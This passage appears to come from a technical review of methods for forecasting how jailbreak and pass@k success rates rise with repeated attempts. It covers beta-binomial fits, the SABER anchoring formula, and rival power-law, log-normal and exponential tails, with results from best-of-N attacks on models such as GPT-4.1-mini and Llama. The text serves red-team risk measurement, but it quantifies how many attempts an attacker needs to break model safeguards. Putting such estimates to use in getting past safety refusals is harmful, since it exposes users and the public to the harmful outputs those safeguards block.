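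For runs that stop at the first success, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a beta-negative-binomial distribution with a correction for the maximum number of attempts. Its likelihood is the same as the beta-binomial's, apart from factors that don't affect the fit, so the tester can use either.

The main weakness is the assumption that the items' success rates follow a Beta distribution. Its two parameters must fit both easy and hard items, and α affects both the overall average and the left tail, so an excess of easy items can change the forecast for the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues prove that, as the number of attempts grows, the fit approaches the Beta distribution that best matches the items' true success rates. They note that this distribution's prediction can still differ from the true success rate, so more attempts cannot correct a wrong choice of distribution.

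They tested the method on data from Brown and colleagues and from Hughes and colleagues. They gave each forecast a small total budget of attempts and compared it with success rates calculated from the full data at up to 1,000 attempts. In one comparison, the budget was 10,000 attempts for the whole test set, or roughly 80 per item. The beta-binomial forecasts were closest to these rates across models and datasets. For some models, their mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods, or a typical error about three times smaller.

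The comparison favours their method in two ways. Only the beta-binomial fit received adaptively allocated attempts, and the competing regression was the version whose predictions can exceed 100%. The attack results are also questionable. Kazdan and colleagues describe the data as the number of successes in 10,000 trials on each item, but Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, so such counts should not exist for the attacks. The results for mathematics and programming are more trustworthy.

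Kazdan and colleagues are cautious about larger extrapolations. Companies that run the most advanced models need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond 10,000 attempts, but they can also measure with many more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues suggest that fitting a power law might work better with that much data than it did in their tests.

*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* applies the same idea to programming tasks. It pools information across tasks to estimate the whole pass@k curve from few attempts, and uses the fitted model to judge whether further sampling is likely to help.

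### Anchoring the curve at the measured point

Feng and colleagues fit the same beta-binomial model, but use only part of the result. Their method is called SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". Under a Beta(α, β) distribution, as shown earlier, the failure rate at large N is approximately [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α). The same expression holds at n, with the same constant in brackets. Dividing one by the other removes the constant, and with it β:

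success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n)·(n/N)^α

The forecast now starts at the success rate measured at n, and the fitted distribution supplies only the exponent α. If the fitted Beta distribution puts the whole curve too high or too low at n, anchoring corrects the error. Anchoring doesn't help if α is wrong or if the exponent changes between n and N, as Biroli argues it does.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fitted exponent is 0.4. At 10,000 attempts, n/N is 0.01, and 0.01^0.4 is 0.158. The remaining failure rate is 40% times 0.158, or 6.3%, so the forecast success rate is 93.7%. An exponent of 0.3 would give 90.0%, and 0.5 would give 96.0%. The plug-in formula can't exceed 60% for any N, because the other 40% of requests had no successes in the first 100 attempts.

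Feng and colleagues tested the method on all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests to establish the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. For the forecast, they drew 100 of those attempts per request at random and repeated this five times.

The anchored forecasts had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in formula. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve errors in the results table average 1.66. Half of the combinations reached more than 97% success at 1,000 attempts, so forecasts for them could be at most 3 points too high. In the other half, the mean error was 2.5 points for the anchored forecast and 17.3 for the plug-in formula.

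For random text alterations on GPT-4.1-mini, the forecast with one judge was 89.4% and the true rate was 92.6%. With the other judge, the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%, the largest error of the twelve. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but have no explanation for it.

Errors in percentage points also look smaller when success is close to 100%. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast success rate was 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted number of unbroken requests was 2.7 times the true number.

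Increasing the budget from 50 to 200 attempts per request reduced the fitted distribution's mean error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 to 1.3 points. The plug-in formula's error fell much more, from 14.1 to 5.5 points, because fewer requests had no successes. The advantage of fitting a distribution is therefore largest when the budget is small compared with N. In one combination, a fit to 10 attempts per request predicted success at 50 attempts to within 0.25 points, while the plug-in formula was off by 22.7. In another, the fit was off by 1.8 points and the plug-in formula by 5.5.

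Feng and colleagues also tried two variants. One puts the fitted α and β into the approximate formula for the failure rate. They call it "SABER-Plugin", although it is unrelated to substituting c/n for p. The other fits the straight line of Hughes and colleagues, with both logarithms. Anchoring gave the lowest error of the three when extrapolating from 100 attempts to 500 and from 200 to 1,000. This is a fairer test of the straight line than the one by Kazdan and colleagues, although the extrapolations are only fivefold.

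Anchoring requires a reliable success rate at some number of attempts, n, that every item has reached. When Feng and colleagues gave requests different numbers of attempts, averaging 50, and forecast success at 200, SABER-Plugin's error was 0.8 points lower than the anchored version's. With more attempts and higher targets, the anchored version was slightly better again.

Nine of the twelve sets of counts passed a statistical test of the Beta assumption. The other three had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The test result did not reliably indicate how accurate a forecast would be. The two sets that clearly failed had forecast errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the largest error came from a set with a borderline result.

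All these tests extrapolate by a factor of twenty or less, so they provide no direct evidence about the hundredfold step in the worked example. They also do not show that SABER is more accurate than the original forecasts by Hughes and colleagues, who used different models, stopped at the first success and counted only successes that a person had confirmed.

### When n is too small for the approximation

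The anchored formula relies on an approximation for large N that must also be accurate at n. It becomes poor when β is large compared with n, because the curve has not yet settled into its power law. Feng and colleagues give a simple correction, which is to replace n and N in the formula with

n + β + (α − 1)/2 and N + β + (α − 1)/2

In eight of their twelve fits, β was above 2, and it reached 16.2, although they say that common attacks usually have β below 2, where the correction hardly matters once N reaches 20. With β at 16.2 and the fitted α of 0.54, a forecast from 10 attempts to 50 multiplies the failure rate by 0.42 without the correction and by 0.60 with it, so the uncorrected forecast would predict too much success. From 100 attempts to 1,000, the factors are 0.29 and 0.31. The fit already provides β, so there is little reason to leave the correction out.

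### How uncertain the forecast is

The beta-binomial fit also provides a standard error for α, which Feng and colleagues turn into an interval for the forecast. Let α_low and α_high be the fitted α minus and plus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% interval for the success rate at N runs from

1 − (1 − success rate at n)·(n/N)^α_low

to

1 − (1 − success rate at n)·(n/N)^α_high

For a test set like the one in the worked example, with 159 requests, 100 attempts at each and a true exponent of 0.4, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.056. The estimated exponent could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.29 to 0.51, which puts the forecast at 10,000 attempts between 89.5% and 96.2%. The exponents of 0.3 and 0.5 used above therefore span roughly the range of estimates to expect from a test set of this size.

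The interval narrows in percentage points as success approaches 100%, which can make distant forecasts look more certain than they are. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the predicted failure rate at 10,000 attempts from 10.0% to 4.0%, a factor of 2.5. At a million attempts, the same change lowers it from 2.5% to 0.4%, a factor of 6.3. The ratio is the more useful measure of uncertainty about how many requests remain unbroken.

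The interval treats the measured success rate at n as exact. If the 159 requests are a random sample from a larger population, the 60% is uncertain by about 7.6 points either way. With the exponent fixed at 0.4, this alone would make the forecast range from 92.5% to 94.9%. The interval also assumes that p follows a Beta distribution and that the judge makes no errors, so it is best read as a minimum for the true uncertainty.

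### How many attempts reach a target rate

A tester may instead want to know how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, written τ. Setting the failure rate in the anchored formula equal to 1 − τ and solving for N gives

N = n·[(1 − success rate at n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

For a target above the measured success rate, the fraction in brackets is greater than 1, so a smaller exponent means a larger N. Raising success from 60% at 100 attempts to 95% means cutting the failure rate from 40% to 5%, so the fraction is 8. With an exponent of 0.5, this takes 100·8² = 6,400 attempts. It takes about 18,100 with an exponent of 0.4, and about 102,400 with 0.3.

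Risk grows faster with N when α is larger, as the formula from Feng and colleagues and the worked example both show. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse. They write that a small α makes risk grow quickly, so that the number of attempts needed for a high success rate can be "surprisingly modest", and that a larger α means slower growth. An evaluator who followed their description would think that a model with a low exponent was easy to break with more attempts, although extra attempts achieve least on that model.

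The required N is also much more sensitive to the exponent than the success rate is. In the example, changing the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the forecast success rate at 10,000 attempts by 6 points, but reduces the number of attempts needed to reach 95% by a factor of 16. Anyone reporting a required N should therefore calculate it at both ends of the interval for α.

Feng and colleagues checked three predictions of how many attempts it would take to reach a target of 95%, each made from a budget of 200 attempts per request. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors of 4% to 19% are small, but reaching the target always took less than two and a half times the budget. In the worked example, with an exponent of 0.4, it takes 181 times the budget.

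## Telling a power law from other curves

Extrapolating from a fitted exponent is reliable only if the exponent stays the same beyond the measured range. This requires the distribution of p to have a polynomial left tail, meaning that the density near zero is proportional to a power of p. Other left tails produce curves that look much like a power law over the first hundred attempts and then diverge from it.

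Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of items within 100 attempts. The table extends the success rate past 100 attempts under four assumptions about the items with small p.

| Left tail | 10 attempts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, exponent 0.3 | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92.5% |
| Log-normal | 47% | 70% | 87% | 96% |
| No item has p below 0.001 | 35% | 70% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 30% of items have p = 0 | 46% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

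Under the polynomial tail, making a hundred times as many attempts multiplies the failure rate by 100^(−0.3), or 0.25, which lowers it from 30% to 7.5%. In the log-normal row, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve whose width is chosen so that the failure rate also has a slope of 0.3 at 100 attempts. The next row multiplies the power law by an exponential factor. If the smallest p were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, that factor would become important only after more attempts, and the success rate at 10,000 attempts would be 97.2%. In the last row, every item that can succeed has p = 0.1.

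The measured success rate at 100 attempts is the same for every forecast, but the number of requests forecast to remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts ranges from 0 to 48 in a test set of 159. The power law forecast is 12.

### The sign of each tail

The local exponent is the most useful quantity for telling these curves apart. Between two numbers of attempts, N₁ and N₂, with failure rates F₁ and F₂, it is

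log(F₁/F₂) / log(N₂/N₁)

| Distribution of p near zero | Failure rate at large N | Local exponent as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Density proportional to p^(b−1) | proportional to N^(−b) | settles at b |
| Log-normal | falls faster than any power law | keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N |
| Smallest p is l, above zero | proportional to N^(−ν)·(1 − l)^N | about ν + l·N, so it rises in proportion to N |
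| A share π₀ of items has p = 0 | approaches π₀ | falls towards zero |

Here ν describes how the items are spread just above the smallest p. A histogram of log p shows the same differences if there are enough attempts to measure p for the hard items. With the counts on a logarithmic axis, a polynomial tail falls to the left in a straight line, a log-normal tail curves downward, and a minimum p gives a sharp edge.

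A rising local exponent of the failure rate does not by itself rule out the empirical law, because the law describes −log(success), not the failure rate. Under the law fitted to text attacks on GPT-4o, with b = 0.395, this exponent is 0.04 at one attempt, 0.29 at 100 and 0.38 at 10,000, approaching b from below. A local exponent that keeps rising after success is high would be evidence against the law, as would a slope of −log(success) that changes steadily.

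If every item has had n attempts, you can estimate the local exponent at n without drawing a curve by dividing the number of items with exactly one success by the number with none. This works because the nth attempt lowers the failure probability of an item with success rate p by p(1 − p)^(n−1), and the probability of exactly one success in n attempts is n times that.

In the example, about 48 of 159 items would have no success in 100 attempts. With an exponent of 0.3, about 14 items would have exactly one success and about 9 would have exactly two. If the 48 items were instead impossible and the others had p = 0.1, there would be an 81% chance that no item had one or two successes. Counting these items therefore distinguishes a curve that has leveled off from one that is still rising, but it can't distinguish a polynomial tail from a log-normal one with the same slope at n. The count also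 requires an accurate judge, because one that marked one failed output in a thousand as a success would give about four of the 48 impossible items exactly one false success.

### The case for an exponential finish

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied attackers who add text to weaken a model's refusals and then sample the model repeatedly. With no added text or a weak attack, the attacker's failure rate followed a power law. A strong attack could add an exponential factor, which made the failure rate fall much faster.

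Their explanation concerns the items on which the model is safest. Let 1 − l be the highest probability of a safe output that any item can approach, so that l is the smallest possible p. They assume that the share of items whose safe probability lies within a small fraction ε of this maximum is

share ≈ c·ε^ν

for some constants c > 0 and ν ≥ 0. Their theorem then gives, for large N,

failure rate at N ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·N^(−ν)·(1 − l)^N

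Each output for an item is safe with probability (1 − l)(1 − ε), so the chance that N outputs are all safe is (1 − l)^N·(1 − ε)^N. The first factor is the same for every item, so averaging over items leaves it unchanged. Averaging the second factor works as in the earlier derivation of the power law, with ε in place of p, and gives c·Γ(ν + 1)·N^(−ν).

If l is zero and ν is positive, the exponential factor disappears and the theorem gives the ordinary power law, with ν as the exponent b. If l and ν are both zero, a share c of the items has p exactly zero, and the failure rate levels off at c. The theorem therefore covers three rows of the table above, but not the log-normal tail, which contains arbitrarily small values of p but whose density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero.

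On the plot of log(−log(success)) against log N, the exponential factor adds a term close to −l·N to the straight line. This term is too small to see while N is well below 1/l, but then bends the line sharply downward as N grows.

Halder and colleagues saw this bend when they attacked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed approximately straight under attack. They conclude that the curve's shape depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training. According to the abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, the main trends held for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods and two sets of harmful requests. The researchers also built a theoretical model, based on the physics of disordered magnets, in which a strong attack acts like an external field and produces the minimum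 p that the theorem requires.

The theorem is sound, but it requires p to stay above some minimum however many requests are added, and a bend in a measured curve does not establish that. The bend could come from errors in judging the outputs. In these experiments, another language model, Mistral-7B, decided which outputs were unsafe, and if it wrongly flagged even 1% of safe outputs, no request could have a measured p below 0.01. The bend could also come from the size of the test set, because any finite set of requests with nonzero success rates has a smallest p.

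### The case for an exponent that never settles

Biroli argues that there is no fixed exponent to find and that the exponential finish comes from the size of the test set.

Biroli's model treats a refusal as a barrier that an attempt has to cross. The barrier has one part that belongs to the request and another that depends on the version of the prompt. Five numbers describe how both parts vary across requests, but if each attempt uses a new version, only the average success rate over versions matters. The model then needs only two numbers. Define the effective barrier of a request as

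E = −log p

and suppose that E follows a normal distribution across requests, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This makes p log-normal. A request with E = 4.6 has p = 0.01, and one with E = 9.2 has p = 0.0001. The failure rate is approximately the average of exp(−N·e^(−E)) over this distribution, and its local exponent is approximately

W/σ² + W/(2(1 + W)²)

where W is the number that satisfies W·e^W = σ²·N·e^(−μ). For very large N, the exponent grows like log(N·e^(−μ))/σ². Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises it by about the same amount, and more when the requests are similar in difficulty.

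A log-normal distribution differs from the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues fit to the same kind of data only in the shape of the left tail. The Beta has enough very small values of p to keep the exponent constant, while the log-normal has fewer, so its failure rate eventually falls faster.

The clearest evidence comes from the larger of the two Qwen models that Biroli attacked 10,000 times per request. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request accounted for more than half of the model's failure rate, so the size of the test set should have had little effect on the exponents below.

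| Local exponent of the failure rate | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Formula with the constants fitted to Granite's labels | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.21 |
| Measured, HarmBench classifier as judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Biroli's prediction for the HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

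Under the stricter HarmBench classifier, the predicted and measured exponents agree closely. The empirical law of Hughes and colleagues, fitted to the first 100 attempts, gives a local exponent that stays between 0.13 and 0.28. The rise in the local exponent is therefore too large to be the usual approach to a constant b.

The second row, calculated from the formula with Biroli's published constants, agrees less well. The exponent under Granite's labels rises, but beyond a few hundred attempts it rises more slowly than a log-normal distribution predicts. The data support a rising exponent more strongly than they support a log-normal distribution.

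Biroli also tested the distribution of the estimated barriers across requests, and it looked normal. With 100 to 400 requests, though, such a test mostly checks the middle of the distribution, whereas a forecast at large N depends on the few requests at its far end.

### When the hardest item takes over

In a finite test set, the failure rate is an average of exponentials, one for each item. Eventually the item with the smallest p contributes almost all of it. If the test set has P items, the failure rate is then close to

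(1 − smallest p)^N / P

This is exponential whatever distribution the items came from. Biroli places the change to exponential at roughly N = 1/(smallest p). For the smaller Qwen model under Granite's labels, each of the 400 requests succeeded at least 90 times in 10,000, so the smallest p was about 0.009 and the change came at about 111 attempts. The local exponent then rose from about 2 to about 100.

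To check this explanation, Biroli drew 300 random subsets of the requests at each size and plotted their failure rates. Each curve followed the general law until the hardest request in the subset dominated the failure rate, and then it fell exponentially. The exponential fall began at larger N for larger subsets. If it had come from a fixed minimum p shared by many requests, adding requests would have barely changed where it began.

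The test used Granite's labels, which were nearly all false on the hardest requests, so the smallest measured p, 0.9%, mostly reflects Granite's errors. In the subsets, the break moves as a set grows to 400 requests. It might not keep moving in larger sets, and a judge's errors would stop it at some point. Under the HarmBench classifier, the exponential finish did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's fit puts it at about 20,000.

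The size of the test set could also explain the contrast Halder and colleagues found between strong and weak models, though Biroli did not reanalyse their data. An attack that is strong relative to a model raises p for every request, including the hardest, so the final exponential stage begins early enough to measure. On a more resistant model, the hardest request has a much smaller p, and the experiment ends before that request dominates the curve.

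How soon the exponential finish appears depends heavily on the exponent b. If the items' success rates follow a Beta(b, 1) distribution, the hardest of 159 items typically needs around 159^(1/b) attempts, which is about 320,000 for b = 0.4, 159 for b = 1 and 13 for b = 2. For the exponents in most published fits, a test set of ordinary size therefore won't show an exponential finish within 10,000 attempts. It will show one quickly when nearly all the items are easy.

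Under both explanations, the test set's remaining failure rate falls exponentially once every item has succeeded several times, and a forecast for those same items should include that decline. The explanations differ in what they imply for the larger population of requests from which the test set was sampled. If the exponential decline results from the sample's limited size, extending it to new requests would predict far too few failures.

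### How well the rising exponent forecasts

Biroli fitted the five-number model to data with at most 100 versions of each prompt and predicted the failure rate with up to 10,000 versions. Under Granite's labels, the five-number model's average error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate was 0.09 for both Qwen models, so the predicted rate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.23. A fitted Beta distribution had errors of 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.29 on the larger one, which correspond to factors of 1.66 and 1.95.

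The model was also more accurate with other labels. Across three ways of labelling the outputs, its errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.10 to 0.29 for the Beta distribution and 0.15 to 1.30 for a power law.

Although these forecasts had a limit of 100, they used 30,000 outputs per request, because Biroli sampled each of the 100 versions 300 times. That is three times as many outputs as in the run being predicted. The experiment tests the shape of the curve well, but it does not show that a tester with only 100 attempts per request can forecast success at 10,000 as accurately.

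On the smaller model, the advantage also matters little in practice. The log-normal and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only where the failure rate fell below 0.1%, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. The larger model gives stronger evidence because the two forecasts diverged within a few hundred attempts, while many requests were still unbroken.

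Biroli then fitted the model to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half. Under the two stricter sets of labels, the model's errors were 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution. Under Granite's labels on the smaller model, the average error was 0.46, or a factor of nearly three, because one or two requests determined the end of each half's curve. The Beta distribution's average error was 0.59.

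A smaller check used 200 requests from HarmBench, whereas the main results used requests from AdvBench, another public collection. With Granite as judge, a fit to 50 versions of each prompt predicted the failure rate up to 1,950 attempts with an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the Beta distribution and 0.78 for a power law. With stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the 200 requests never succeeded, depending on the labels, and every method had an error below 0.04. So few requests were broken in that range that the methods made similar predictions.

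All these results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models had runs of 10,000 attempts. The main results come from one English dataset. Most experiments added noise inside the model, which an attacker using a commercial service cannot do. Biroli found that the general form of the model also fitted random changes to the prompt text, but tested this on only one language model, with up to 100 versions.

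The fitted constants also depend on the strength of the attack. When Biroli doubled the noise strength, from its weakest setting to the one used in the main experiments, the spread σ fell from 1.60 to 0.54. The exponent grows at a rate proportional to 1/σ², so it would rise almost nine times as fast under the stronger noise. A stronger attack can make a curve look close to exponential without any minimum p. This is another way to produce the pattern that Halder and colleagues reported.

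### The Llama 3 8B exception

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is a good test case because researchers have described the curve for the same attack on it both as reaching a plateau and as falling faster than any power law. Hughes and colleagues report 94% success and a curve that flattens at large N. Schaeffer and colleagues report that every request succeeded within the budget, and conclude that there was no left tail to produce a power law.

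The difference probably comes from about ten of the 159 requests, where human reviewers overruled the automatic judge after the attack had stopped. Success levels off at 94% if these requests count as failures, whereas keeping the automatic flags makes every request a success and the curve approaches 100% exponentially. Neither count is quite right, because we know only that these requests had not succeeded by the time their attacks stopped. A likelihood fit can use that information without deciding whether they would have succeeded later.

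If the automatic labels are correct, the result has two possible explanations. Under the theorem of Halder and colleagues, the attack would be strong enough, relative to a small model, to leave no request with p near zero. In Biroli's account, the 159 requests were too few to include a sufficiently hard one, so the exponential finish comes from the limited sample rather than the model.

Biroli's experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is evidence that the missing tail is not a property of Llama models. Under the noise attack, with Granite as judge, the model's barriers had a spread of 1.89, the widest of the five models tested. Ten of the 100 requests had no success in 1,280 outputs each. The two experiments used different attacks and judges, and perhaps different versions of the model, since Hughes and colleagues call theirs Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another.

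Testing more requests of the same kind would help to decide between the explanations. Suppose the set were doubled from 159 requests to 318. With a true minimum p, the exponential finish would stay where it was. With a polynomial tail and b = 0.4, the hardest request would typically need 5.7 times as many attempts. With a log-normal tail and σ = 1.76, it would need only about 1.5 times as many, and random variation in which requests were drawn could easily hide that shift. Separating a log-normal tail from a true minimum would therefore take a much larger set.

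### Would a rising exponent explain the low forecasts?

When Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts to forecast success at 10,000, their forecasts were too low for models that ended with high success rates. An exponent that rises with N would cause this error, because a straight line fitted to the early part of the curve would be too shallow for the rest.

The published curves give this idea limited support. The slope of −log(success) between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts was steeper than between 100 and 1,000 for two models, rising from 0.44 to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini and from 0.38 to 0.39 for GPT-4o. It stayed level or fell for the other four models in the table of text attacks.

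A log-normal curve also predicts success at 10,000 attempts less accurately than a power law when both are drawn through the published rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts. It overestimates success for all six models, by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with the power law's average error of 0.6 points. The largest overestimates are 6.1 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 4.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

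However, the reshuffling that produced the published curves could have hidden a rising exponent. As calculated earlier, reshuffling should make a constant exponent of 0.4 look like 0.26 over the last tenfold range. GPT-4o's slope instead stayed at 0.39 over that range, which could happen if the true exponent rose while reshuffling flattened the curve.

Reshuffling short records is enough to explain why the forecasts were low, though a rising exponent may have added to the error. The two causes can't be separated using the published rates, because the attacks stopped at the first success. A run that continued to the full budget on every request would not need reshuffling, and its local exponents would show whether the exponent rises.

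### Whether success levels off

Hughes and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts may eventually succeed on any request, although they add that much larger runs would have to confirm this. Their fitted law cannot support the suggestion, because exp(−a·N^(−b)) approaches 100% as N grows for every positive a and b. The law would therefore predict eventual success on every request even if some were impossible.

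Breaking every request could also take far more attempts than any experiment has made. Under the law fitted to GPT-4o, the expected number of unbroken requests among the 159 would fall below one only after about 10 million attempts per request. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it would take about 7 billion.

The alternative is to add impossible items to the model explicitly. A zero-inflated Beta distribution gives a share π₀ of items a success rate of exactly zero and draws the others from a Beta distribution. Its failure rate is

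π₀ + (1 − π₀)·B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

Bay and Yearick prove the general version of this result. If a fraction π₀ of the items is impossible, success approaches a ceiling of 1 − π₀ as attempts increase, whatever the distribution of the other items. They describe the impossible items as a limit of the model's capability, but a wrong answer key or a filter that always blocks a request would have the same effect on the measured curve, however capable the model was.

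It is hard to estimate π₀ from a short run, because a group of impossible items looks much like a long left tail. The power law at the start of this section has failure rates of 60% at 10 attempts and 30% at 100. A second curve passes through the same two points if 10% of items are impossible and the failure rate among the rest follows a steeper power law, with an exponent of about 0.4. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at 30 attempts, but at 10,000 attempts the failure rate is 7.5% on the first curve and 13.2% on the second.

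Biroli's results show that a request can fail many times without being impossible. On the larger Qwen model, 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts when success required both judges to agree. A log-normal distribution with no impossible requests still predicted the failure rate to within about 5% on average. This does not prove the 43 requests would succeed with more attempts, but the curve gives no reason to add a plateau.

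The mathematics data are slightly more suggestive of a ceiling on coverage. On the MATH problems, Bay and Yearick give average single-attempt success rates of 27% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 48% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but both reached about 98% coverage after 10,000 attempts. The stronger model's advantage had disappeared by then, as it would if a few problems were impossible for both models or had faulty reference answers. But with 128 problems, the missing 2% is only two or three problems, and a tester would learn more from reading them than from fitting another parameter.

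A forecast at a particular N is almost the same whether the hardest items have p = 0 or a p far below 1/N. An item with p = 0.0000001, for example, has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts. The uncertainty comes from items with p between about 1/N and 1/n, where n is the number of attempts made so far. These items have probably not succeeded yet but probably will by N.

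## Comparing models, attacks and defences whose curves cross

A test with one attempt per item measures the average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This average depends mostly on the items where attempts succeed fairly often, but success at large N depends on how many items have p close to zero. One model, attack or defence can therefore look better than another with few attempts per item and worse with many.

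### Two attacks on the same model

Feng and colleagues found such a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to write attack text, and the other attack randomly changes the text of the request. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate at one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

The Beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to the success counts explain why. They are Beta(0.16, 0.44) for ADV-LLM and Beta(0.37, 2.14) for the random changes. The fitted columns below use these values in the exact beta-binomial formula.

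| Attempts | ADV-LLM, fitted | Random changes, fitted | ADV-LLM, measured | Random changes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 14.7% | – | – |
| 9 | 48.0% | 48.1% | – | – |
| 15 | 52.1% | 55.9% | – | – |
| 200 | 68.3% | 82.4% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| 1,000 | 75.5% | 90.3% | 75.2% | 92.6% |

The fitted curves cross at nine attempts. According to the fits, ADV-LLM succeeds more than half the time on 25% of the requests, compared with 7% for the random changes, which gives it a large lead at one attempt. But it also succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts on 26% of the requests, compared with 11% for the random changes, so it falls behind at large N.

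If two failure rates follow C₁·N^(−b₁) and C₂·N^(−b₂), they are equal at

N = (C₂/C₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁))

Here the constants are 0.74 and 1.25 and the exponents are 0.16 and 0.37, so the formula gives a crossing at about 12 attempts. The exact crossing is at nine attempts, and the formula is off because the power law is only approximate at such small N. A predicted crossing can be uncertain because it is sensitive to the difference between the exponents. If that difference were 0.11 instead of 0.21, the same constants would put the crossing at about 120 attempts.

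The text attacks of Hughes and colleagues include a less convincing example of crossing curves. Claude 3 Opus was slightly easier to break than GPT-4o Mini at 100 attempts and slightly harder at 10,000. But the models differed by only three or four requests at each point, and the judging procedure probably flattened the end of the Opus curve.

### When a crossing is possible

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, gives a formula for the gap between two curves. Let F₁(u) and F₂(u) be the shares of items with p below u under two attacks or models. The second success rate minus the first is

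N · ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^(N−1) · [F₁(u) − F₂(u)] du

As N grows, the factor (1 − u)^(N−1) shifts weight towards values of u near zero. Yang proves that the gap between the two curves cannot change sign more often than F₁ − F₂ does. If one attack leaves fewer items below every threshold u, it therefore leads at every N. For the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, F₁ − F₂ changes sign once, so their fitted curves cross exactly once.

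### Do base models overtake reinforcement-trained ones?

Researchers have argued most about crossings in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In this training, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and the training makes correct attempts more likely. The base model is the model before this training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from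 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered success at 256 attempts.

After training, more problems had a success rate p near 100%, fewer had a low p, and more were never solved. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME competition problems that a trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

Some replies object that many of the base model's successes after a large number of attempts are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) also required the written reasoning to be correct. Under this rule, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024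 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose counting only the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen reliability. Their paper is also called *Beyond Pass@k* but is separate from the one on coding agents. Their metric measures the share of items with p above a threshold. Using it changes how popular training methods rank.

But guessing cannot fully explain the crossing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found that the curves crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

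Yang questions how many of the published crossings are real. Because the points on a curve are not independent, Yang calculates a confidence band for the whole difference curve instead of separate error bars at each N. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some N and entirely below zero at a larger one. Yang retested four trained models from the study by Yue and colleagues. All four curves appeared to cross those of their base models, but only one crossing met this standard, and it did so narrowly and no longer met it after a correction for testing many models.

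The limit on answer length also affects whether the curves cross, because an answer that gets cut off counts as a failure. At about 8,000 tokens (pieces of text), one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version, DeepScaleR, in 12.2%, and their curves did not cross. At about 16,000 tokens the curves appeared to cross, but the crossing met Yang's standard only at about 32,000.

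Yang then used the longest limit to make 128 attempts at each of 1,060 new competition problems. The table gives each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Where the base model first leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | between 11 and 61 attempts |
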